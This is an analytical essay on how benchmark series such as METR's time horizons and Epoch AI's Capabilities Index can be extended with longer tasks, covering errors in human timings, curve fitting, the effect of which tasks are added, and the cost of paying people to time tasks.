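That improvement is difficult to turn into a time horizon because a researcher's grade doesn't measure how long the work takes a person. METR would have to determine which grades count as a pass and how long a person needs to earn one. Knowing how often people's own designs pass would also help. A stricter pass mark makes every agent look weaker, and no pass mark is obviously correct.

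The small number of judgment tasks makes their trend uncertain as well. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports, and he expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. A maintainer could add more tasks, but an expert would have to spend time grading each attempt, and graders may change their standards as they get used to better work. Mixing some old answers in with the new ones, without telling the graders which are which, would at least reveal such a change.

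Companies' own data also suggest that agents do worse outside a suite of well-specified tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models performed worse on work assigned by its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also describes an analysis in which the author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons at 80% success. Naam got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The figures extrapolated from METR's chart were about 11 hours and 5 hours, or 41 and 33 times higher.

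Some of that gap may come from context rather than judgment. An employee who knows the code might need 15 minutes for a job that would take a newcomer several hours, and METR's times are for newcomers. The same job would count as short in the company's data and long in METR's, even if an agent did equally well in both settings. This could explain a good part of a 40-fold difference, but probably not all of it, since METR's own agents also did worse when it scored their work holistically. A maintainer could separate the two effects by timing an employee and a newcomer on some of the same real jobs, then grading the agents' work by program and by hand.

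## Checking that longer tasks continue the same scale

Long tasks continue the old scale only if METR measures human time the same way at 40 hours as at 40 minutes, and if doubling the human time adds as much difficulty for AI among long tasks as among short ones. Measuring tasks by human time seems to avoid linking error, because a 40-hour task takes people 40 hours whichever agents attempt it, but it does not guarantee either condition.

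### Errors that leave the trend alone

Suppose METR's contractors all work at half the speed of ordinary professionals. Every human time in the suite, and therefore every horizon, is then twice what it should be. The doubling time is still right, because measured growth from 2 hours to 16 is three doublings, the same as the true growth from 1 hour to 8.

ErnestScribbler found much the same in a reanalysis of METR's results, posted on 29 November 2026. METR treats each human time as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the trend:

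| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals around the horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift human times systematically, by as much as people typically differ from each other | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Any variation tried | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

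A factor of 2.3 is a large error for anyone who needs the actual number of hours. It would turn a 12-hour horizon into 5 hours or 28. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it equals more than four months of progress, while a 10% error in the doubling time is only about 11 days.

Including failed attempts raises the horizons because it makes the estimated task times longer than those based on successful attempts alone. METR deliberately excludes them because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length, as it explains in its January note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026). The right correction is therefore probably smaller than 28–47%, but unlikely to be zero.

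### Errors that grow with task length

ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. A maintainer would have good reason to do this, since a weaker programmer might never finish a long project. But stronger programmers also finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be shorter than if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them. This could change the doubling time, but the available data were not enough to test for this bias.

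Suppose the people who time the 16-hour tasks work 1.5 times as fast as those who time the one-hour tasks. A task that would take the slower group 16 hours is then recorded as taking 10 hours 40 minutes. If the best agents' horizon really grew from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it doubled every 4 months, but on this suite it would seem to double more slowly, every 4.7 months.

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. A maintainer starting a new suite can avoid the problem by recording who was timed on each task and having some people do both short and long ones. The maintainer could then estimate how fast each person works and adjust the human times accordingly.

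Estimated times can cause the same kind of error in either direction if experts tend to misjudge long projects more than short ones. This should have little effect on the long-run trend because the lengths of METR's tasks span a range of 10,000 to 1, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, the range would be about 12 doublings, a change of about 8%.

The recent trend is much less protected from errors in task times. If the horizon grew from 2 hours to 16 in a year, it doubled three times, or once every four months. If the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, it doubled only twice, or once every six months. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the times for long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. The finding that doubling times are robust is therefore better evidence for the trend over many years than for a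 change of pace in the last year.

### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look

Random errors can also bias the horizon, even if they are as often too high as too low. In the March note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026), Alexander Barry used tasks that several people had finished to infer that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length. For estimated times, the factor was about four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error a lot. By the same figures, the geometric mean of three successful times would be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

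These errors matter most for the longest tasks in a suite. There are fewer tasks at 60 hours than at 15, so a task listed at 30 hours is more likely to be a 15-hour task whose time was overestimated than a 60-hour task whose time was underestimated. The listed times for the longest tasks are therefore mostly too high, and an agent that passes those tasks gets a horizon that is too long.

METR tested how much this matters in two ways. One was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so these horizons don't depend on a few greatly exaggerated task lengths.

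The other method was to add more random error to the human times, see how much the horizons changed, and extrapolate backwards to what they would be with no error. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thought the data already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

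The corrected estimates agreed with each other better than the original ones. METR repeated the calculation with three other curves, and the corrected horizons all fell between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. One of those curves, which had the same slope for every agent, needed a correction of only 6% because its original horizon was lower. It also predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any other curve METR tried. A shared slope therefore seems a better default than METR's usual practice of fitting a slope for each agent, at least near the top of a suite.

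METR points out in its limitations note that, with separate slopes, an agent's 80% horizon can also get shorter when the agent improves on tasks it passes about 20% of the time. This happens because the better results on hard tasks make the whole curve shallower. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information, but a maintainer can't mistake a change in slope for a change in reliability.

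METR found that errors in task length did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The errors mattered only once agents neared the longest tasks in the suite, so they could make recent progress look faster than it was.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even perfect human times would not guarantee a consistent scale, because tasks that take people twice as long may not be harder for AI by a constant amount. METR's formula assumes that they are. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve:

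log-odds of success = a − b × f(log2(human time))

Here a depends on the agent, as before, while b and f are the same for all agents. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can curve but can't decrease, so a longer task is never easier on average than a shorter one. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's with the same slope for every agent.

METR had already tried flexible curves in its March note, but those curves, fitted separately to each agent, predicted no better than the straight line with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think their curve predicted better because all the agents share it. One agent's results on 228 tasks are too few to show where difficulty rises slowly, but the combined results of 26 agents can show it.

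They also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the curve. Tasks from the same family tend to fall on the same side of the curve. This version also accounts for an agent's repeated attempts at a task usually having the same result. The attempts all passed or all failed for 83% of agent-task pairs, while the straight-line fit, which treats attempts as independent, predicted about 60%.

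The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes them 2 minutes.

A made-up example shows how this affects a trend. Suppose that difficulty rises by half a unit in total between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, but by one unit for each doubling in length between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If agents gain one unit of ability every four months, their horizon takes two months to grow tenfold from 3 minutes to 30, and then 13 months to grow tenfold again to 5 hours. The horizon's growth would slow sharply even though ability rose at a steady pace.

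To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group and scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions of their curve did better than the shared-slope straight line on all 12. The straight line had itself beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12.

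Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest models the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions. The result therefore barely changes current horizons. It matters more as evidence that human time can stop tracking difficulty over a wide range of task lengths, even in a suite that METR built carefully and timed mostly with people.

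The cause of the flat stretch is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and the human times are accurate, but neither is certain. If many of the tasks at around 20 minutes are of a type that is easy for AI, the choice of tasks will flatten the curve there. A maintainer who adds long tasks could create another flat stretch in the same way.

### What could happen beyond 30 hours

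No task in TH1.1 takes people more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian thought it looked difficult to extend the suite beyond that. TH2 came out only weeks later, but their concern about the curve still applies to it. They drew a hypothetical curve that follows the data up to a day and then bends, and warned that checks on a straight-line fit would not reveal the bend.

If longer tasks don't continue the same scale, the measured trend could be far off. Suppose that beyond 30 hours, each doubling of human time adds only half as much difficulty as before. Agents that had doubled their horizon every seven months would, with no change in their rate of improvement, start doubling it every three and a half months, which is almost exactly the acceleration people have read from METR's chart.

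Evidence suggests that most of the acceleration has another cause. In February 2026, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used METR's own method to calculate a doubling time of about four months from TH1.1, so the trend was already fast before METR added any tasks longer than 30 hours. But a bend could still affect how much faster the trend appears to have become since then, and a steep stretch could just as easily hide further acceleration.

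The direct test is to run the same agents on tasks from both sides of the boundary. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from earlier examples should pass about 14% of 96-hour tasks if the straight line continues, and about 31% if difficulty stops rising at 30 hours. With 20 tasks of that length, the success rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points from chance alone, so the test could only just distinguish a straight line from a curve that goes flat. Detecting a smaller bend would require more tasks, or several agents of different ability.

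Agreement between the old and new horizons is a weak test when the old intervals are wide. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. But the old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so almost any plausible new estimate would have fallen within it. A more informative test would be to estimate each agent's horizon separately from the old tasks and the new tasks, then check whether the differences are mostly in one direction.

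Inaccurate human times make a bend harder to interpret, and most of the times in TH2 are estimates. Suppose a maintainer writes a batch of long tasks whose true lengths are centred on 40 hours and typically vary by a factor of two either way. If the estimates are as noisy as those METR measured in TH1.1, a task listed at 160 hours would typically take people about 61 hours, and one listed at 10 hours would take about 26. The first task would look 16 times as long as the second when it is about 2.3 times as long.

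If the listed times were poor estimates, an agent's success rate would fall very slowly as the listed time increased, even if difficulty for AI still rose in step with the true time. Having people complete a random sample of the long tasks would help a maintainer tell this apart from a real change in difficulty, but running more agents would not.

For that reason, anyone relying on TH2's horizons should look closely at how METR set the human times. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and human timing in one appendix to their November update and diagnostics for the time horizons in another. The most useful plot for checking the scale would show each task's human time against its difficulty for AI, with different marks for measured and estimated times. If the two groups followed different curves above 30 hours, the estimates would be the likely cause.

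The plot would also show how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Human time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks overall, but Nguyen and Fithian note that this isn't true everywhere. When METR repeated its analysis on tasks that involve understanding videos, it found only a low correlation between human time and AI success. A 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues also found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work. Adding more varied tasks as a suite gets longer could therefore make it more realistic but harder to summarise in hours.

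### Plotting ability instead of hours

A maintainer who doubts the human times can instead estimate the agents' abilities from the same passes and failures and plot those. The estimate uses item response theory, as the ECI does, but applies it to single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian call the results Rasch abilities, after a simple form of the theory in which all tasks have the same slope.

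Their main estimates use human time to help set each task's difficulty. But they also tried estimating abilities and difficulties from the results alone, using the human times only afterwards to convert ability into hours. This predicted success nearly as well, so the basic measurement doesn't seem to need human times.

The abilities formed almost the same series as METR's. After Nguyen and Fithian chose a zero and a unit to match METR's chart, the abilities fitted the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. For horizons spread evenly over eight doublings, from GPT-4's 4 minutes to about 17 hours, that R² would leave a typical difference of about 11% between the two series, which is far smaller than METR's error bars.

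More surprisingly, the abilities matched METR's horizons better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. This is because METR's straight line uses an agent's results on every task, from seconds to 30 hours. The flat stretch covers only a small part of that range, so it has little effect on the agent's overall position. But it has a large effect on the conversion to hours when that position falls inside the stretch. METR's figures for the GPT-4 era are therefore good measures of relative ability but poorer measures of how long a task those models could do. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the curve does bend, such figures should not be called time horizons.

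This makes the trend more credible. If METR's chart has mostly been tracking ability, its past results don't depend much on the exact relation between human time and difficulty. But the match between the chart and ability isn't guaranteed to last. It would have been worse if the curve relating human time to difficulty had bent more, and TH2 adds tasks in the range where nobody had checked that curve.

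Plotting ability also has the drawback that a new task can't be placed on the scale until an agent has passed it, whereas human time can place it before then. If every agent fails a task, the results show only that it is harder than anything they can do, so a 50-hour task and a 500-hour task would look alike. The maintainer also needs agents that have attempted both old and new tasks, which brings back the linking error of a stitched index. METR is in a better position than Epoch AI here because it can run every available agent on every task instead of relying on scores that other people chose to collect, though it will still have gaps where models have been retired.

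Switching to ability does not make forecasts reliable either. Moss fitted TH1.1 with an item response model and tried four shapes for the trend over time. All four fitted the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Measuring the tasks better would not by itself show which shape is right, because the data cover too few years to distinguish them.

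Still, the two scales are most useful together. A maintainer can use tasks of up to 30 hours to work out how ability converts into hours, then apply that conversion to the strongest agents' abilities on the extended suite. Suppose an agent's horizon is 20 hours by this conversion but 40 hours when calculated from the new tasks' human times. The doubling comes from the times assigned to the new tasks rather than from their difficulty for AI, and the maintainer should not count it as progress until people have timed enough of those tasks to justify it.

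## How much the result depends on what is added

Two maintainers could extend the same series with sound tasks and accurate human times and still publish different results because they picked different tasks. How much this matters depends on whether a reader cares about a model's level, meaning its position on the scale, or the rate of progress, meaning how fast the best level rises. The choice of tasks changes the rate only if it shifts the levels of older and newer models by different amounts.

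### What happened when METR changed its suite

TH1.1 moved older and newer models in opposite directions. METR lists both horizons for seven of the 14 models it re-estimated:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
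| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The doubling time for the trend since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, though doublings per year rose by 26%. The horizon grows 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. For the trend since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

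Some of the difference is because the two trends don't use exactly the same models. But a line through only the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 172 days with the old horizons and 151 with the new ones, so re-estimating the horizons alone shortened it by about an eighth.

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is only limited reassurance, because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones, so the first three points on both lines are identical.

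The new doubling time since 2023 is also within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept many of the old tasks, so the two estimates should have been closer together than estimates from two independent sets of tasks.

Gaps between individual models changed too. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on TH1, but only 1.5 times on TH1.1. Measured in doublings, its lead shrank by nearly half.

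### New tasks or new software?

METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect in the same update. It attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a relatively small share to the software. It doesn't put a percentage on either, but it did run three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. These are their horizons in minutes:

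| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, changing the software made very little difference to any of the three models. The results for o3 also support METR's view that the tasks mattered more. If the tasks change first, o3's horizon rises by 23%, and the new software then adds only 3%. If the software changes first, the horizon falls by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. For GPT-4o, whichever change comes first seems to explain most of the drop in its horizon.

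An exact split would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of order. The intervals are also wide (39 to 150 minutes for o3 on the old tasks with Inspect), so some of these differences are probably noise. Maintainers should avoid changing the tasks and the software together if they can. If they can't, running a few models in all four combinations, as METR did, shows roughly which change matters.

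### Can a few tasks move a leading model?

*How to game the METR plot*, an online post from late 2025, argues that that year's headline results depended on a handful of tasks. The best models had horizons of one to four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and their descriptions were public. A company could raise its model's horizon by buying training material on those topics, whether it meant to raise the horizon or just wanted those skills.

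The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR put at 59 minutes. The model passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and according to the post, Anthropic may have been careful about training the model to hack. If so, the model failed the longer tasks partly because it was weak in cybersecurity, not only because they were long.

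If the slope is held fixed and every task has equal weight, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the predicted number of passes equals the actual number. If the suite has n tasks for each doubling in length around the horizon, each extra pass lengthens the horizon by about 1/n of a doubling. With fourteen tasks between one and four hours, there are seven per doubling, so one extra pass lengthens the horizon by about 10%. Passing all six tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed would lengthen it by about 80%.

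Figures from a commenter on the post suggest a similar density of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the 170-task suite and GPT-5 about 70%, a difference of eight or nine tasks, and their horizons were about one doubling apart.

So one lucky pass doesn't matter much, but training on a whole topic could. An 80% increase equals nearly four months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The calculation also explains why the post's writer could roughly reproduce METR's trend from average accuracy alone, since with a fixed slope and equal weights, the estimate depends only on how many tasks a model passed and not on which ones.

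A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the trend is exponential because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The employee said METR's choice of curve isn't the cause, since a cruder straight-line fit also gives an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of nearby lengths and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals.

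Another complaint in the post was that the relation between human time and success looked convincing only because of the very short tasks. A commenter found that removing them hardly changed the slope but lowered the R² from 0.83 to 0.51. One of METR's researchers correctly replied that a narrower range of task lengths lowers the R² even when the relation is real.

These replies support the rate better than they support any one model's level. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper disagreed with some of the post, but put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people overrate time horizons. The post's writer later accepted that the curve mattered little, but still saw a risk in how closely the tasks matched the companies' training priorities. Adding more long tasks on the same topics would not remove that risk.

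### MirrorCode and the weeks-long horizon

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, shows how much the level can depend on the kind of task. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and programming language interpreters. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and see some of the tests, but has no internet access.

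The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the answers. The scorer also runs the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score at launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The release announcement, quoted in Clark (2026), estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

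In one MirrorCode task, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon (METR's estimate for Opus 4.6) and the slope of 0.6 from earlier examples would have about a 16% chance of completing a two-week task and a 3% chance of completing a 17-week one. One success is weak evidence, but successes on long MirrorCode tasks are hard to reconcile with a horizon of hours.

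METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on TH1.1 because MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check their work against, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both. The programs that agents have to rebuild are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results but may contribute.

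If METR had extended its suite mainly with programs like these, the best agents might have had horizons of several weeks. If it had used research problems with no clear test of success, the horizons would probably have been much shorter. The horizons could differ this way even if the human times in both suites were perfectly accurate. MirrorCode's human times are rough, since the range for gotree alone covers three doublings.

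The result also depends on the scoring rules. Epoch AI requires a program to pass every test, so the best copies of gotree count as failures even though they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect. Most attempts in the original paper could use a billion tokens, while those on the current leaderboard can use ten billion and must finish within seven days. The leaderboard also leaves out the smallest programs, and Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard's scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

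If maintainers could predict which tasks are unusually easy for AI, they could correct for the mix of tasks. In June 2026, a researcher tried this with the longer tasks in METR's suite. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher compared these grades with how far four recent models' success rates on each task differed from those predicted from the time it takes humans.

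Only one property, whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches, was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. METR's explanation for MirrorCode could still be right, because the suite covers a narrow range of automatically scored software tasks and the grades may have been poor. But a maintainer can't yet use a checklist of task properties to correct for the mix of tasks, and has to test the effect of each addition directly.

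### Changing the contents of the ECI

For the ECI, Ho and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on their original version. They measured progress at the frontier in raw units, each worth about 24 points on the published scale:

| Data used | Yearly rise in raw units | In ECI points, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.67) | 13 |
| Random subsets of the benchmarks | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.64) | 13 |
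| Main data plus results from before 2023 | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46) | 10 |

The middle row comes from 100 trials that each dropped some benchmarks at random. The typical rate barely changed, and in 95% of the trials it was between about 10 and 15 points a year. Adding about 100 results from before 2023 changed the central estimate more than dropping benchmarks did, so anyone comparing two versions of an index should use the same period and models in both.

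Ho and colleagues found that changing the benchmark that fixes the scale's zero and unit made very little difference to models' estimated abilities, as expected. They also varied the minimum number of benchmarks a model needs to be included in the fit. The estimates stayed similar, but a lower minimum produced more outliers. They show both results as plots, without a summary number.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers' attention to certain benchmarks inflates ability estimates. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine that AI companies had publicly reported with ten that the companies had not. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to eleven weeks. Random splits of the benchmarks often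 gave differences of similar size, so the result isn't statistically significant.

These tests suggest that the ECI's rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. They are weaker evidence of how the rate would change when a maintainer extends the index, because new benchmarks aren't a random selection. They tend to be harder than the old ones, and several may test the same fashionable skill. Zhu's price estimates changed much more when the omitted benchmarks were those with signs of contamination.

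A benchmark's weight can be arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, even though the questions are the same. A maintainer who adds five coding benchmarks and one vision benchmark gives coding more weight, whether or not they meant to.

Individual models' scores are probably less stable than the overall rate of increase. GPT-5 mini scores 145.9 in the September data from Barry (2026), *The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points per year*, but 142.0 in the Epoch AI data behind the earlier FrontierMath example. GPT-5 scores 150 in both, so the gap between the two models is about 4 points in the first dataset and 8 in the second. New benchmarks may not explain all of this difference, since the datasets could also use different results or model settings.

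Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in their main data and about 1.7 with the older results included. Claims of acceleration need particular care, because their method also reported acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated histories that had none. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

### What one score averages over

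GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead in September 2026, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. At the time, Lee also reported scores that Epoch AI calculates from the benchmarks in a single subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A new batch of coding benchmarks could therefore reverse the overall order.

Epoch AI has since revised GPT-6 Astra's overall score to 169, so the new figure is not comparable with the subject scores from September.

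Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing work by the head of its capabilities tracking team, summarises a May analysis in which Claude models did better on software and worse on mathematics, relative to their overall ECI. They have had the software advantage for most of their history. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall scores.

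The choice of benchmarks can by itself put one model ahead of another, because it changes how much each subject counts. Suppose one model has an ability of 169 in coding and 161 in maths, and another has the reverse. If the index weights the subjects equally, both models score 165. If new benchmarks raise coding's weight to three quarters, the first model scores 167 and the second 163. That four-point gap equals more than three months of progress at the frontier.

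The rate can change in the same way. If coding ability rises by 20 points a year and maths by 10, equal weights give a rate of 15 points a year, and the new weights give 17.5. Both rates would be correct averages of what the index contains.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns like this with principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. According to Ho and colleagues, two combinations explained most of the variation. The first was close to general ability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models.

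Individual benchmarks show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues' fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A single ability still predicted most scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

A later reanalysis of the ECI estimated four abilities for each model: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). It also placed groups of people on the same scales. By the summer of 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. On agentic capabilities, the best models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence,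 the best models had probably passed average people but were still behind human experts.

One overall score would hide those differences. But four scores are harder to estimate than one, since each depends on fewer benchmarks. In four of the reanalysis's ten runs, the program reached a second solution that placed the human groups slightly differently, which shifted the dates when models would overtake people by a few months to years. A maintainer would need more data in each subject before relying on such dates.

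### Do the benchmarks mostly agree anyway?

People usually argue that the exact mix of benchmarks can't matter much, because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models rank in exactly the same order on both. This is good reason to expect an index built from different benchmarks to show the same broad rise over several years.

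The correlation between benchmarks is less helpful for comparing the newest models. Part of it comes from including weak and strong models together, since a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. Correlations shrink when scores cover a narrower range. Under the standard statistical formula, an ordinary correlation of 0.73 would drop to about 0.34 if the spread of scores on one benchmark fell to a third. Rank correlations don't follow the formula exactly, but they also shrink. Two benchmarks that agree well on five years of progress can therefore agree poorly on which of the newest models is best.

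New benchmarks may also correlate less well with old ones than the old ones did with each other. Benchmark developers look for abilities that current models lack, and those abilities are the most likely to weaken the correlation. In July, Bogaart and colleagues described EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. Epoch AI found little evidence that they do. If one AI developer solved this problem first, its model could score far above others on such tests without a similar gain elsewhere.

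High index scores don't guarantee success on ordinary work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A maintainer who added many tasks of this kind might get a different order of models and a different rate of progress, and couldn't predict from the old correlations how different they would be.

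### Refitting without each addition

A maintainer can measure this dependence before publishing an update:

1. Keep the models, the software and the scoring rules the same, so that only the contents change.
2. Fit the series with the old contents, then with the old and new contents together.
3. Refit it without each new benchmark or task family, then without each whole subject.
4. After every refit, record the newest model's level, its distance from a model released a year earlier, and the rate of progress.
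5. Publish the range for each quantity, and name the addition that moved it most.

Leaving out whole families and subjects is important because related items can share a fault. Suppose an index puts its newest model at 174, and leaving out any one of seven new benchmarks gives a value between 172 and 175. If leaving out all three new coding benchmarks together gives 168, the model's position depends heavily on coding. Leaving out one coding benchmark at a time doesn't reveal this because the other two still raise the score.

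The same check shows whether one topic is setting the horizon of a task suite. If a suite has seven tasks per doubling of task length, and an agent passes three more tasks in one family than its curve predicts, that family would lengthen the agent's horizon by about 35%. Readers who know that most of those tasks are cybersecurity contests can judge how relevant the longer horizon is to other work.

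The range isn't a confidence interval. Each item has less influence in a large suite, so the refits can agree closely even when the total uncertainty is considerable. Leaving items out also can't show how the result would change if the maintainer added a kind of task that nobody has written yet. The best available evidence on that question is a comparison with a separate benchmark such as MirrorCode.

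New models should also be measured on both the old and new versions for a while. METR published the data for TH1 and TH1.1 together, so outsiders can see that GPT-4's result fell while GPT-5's rose. If the gap between versions is the same for several later models, the change of contents has mostly shifted the level. If the gap keeps widening, the change is also affecting the measured rate of progress. The overlap has to begin while the old version can still separate the best models, because the gap can't be tracked reliably once that version is saturated.

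## What each repair costs

A maintainer who adds longer tasks to a suite must pay once to write each task and time people on it, and again to run and check every new model. For a stitched index, other people write most of the tasks, and nobody needs to be timed. But its running costs also rise when the hardest available benchmarks consist of long agent tasks.

### Paying people to do the tasks

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's staff made 249 of them on tasks that take seconds, so the other 558 attempts took nearly all the hours. Of those 558, 286 succeeded, which works out to almost nine hours of work per success, though most tasks in the suite took people eight hours or less.

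METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job advert for this kind of work, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, 2,529 hours would cost about $250,000 to $630,000. METR also records contractors' screens and audio so that staff can check for cheating, which adds to the cost.

How people are paid can affect the timings. Kwa and colleagues say their bonuses gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, the researchers calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, which they consider artificially low. Paying by the hour regardless of the result would remove the incentive to quit, but the maintainer would then pay in full for every failure.

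Lower pay may change who takes part. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they believe this happened when they cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour in a study of how much AI speeds up programmers. If people who accept the lower rate also work more slowly, the tasks will look longer than they are, and so will the agents' horizons.

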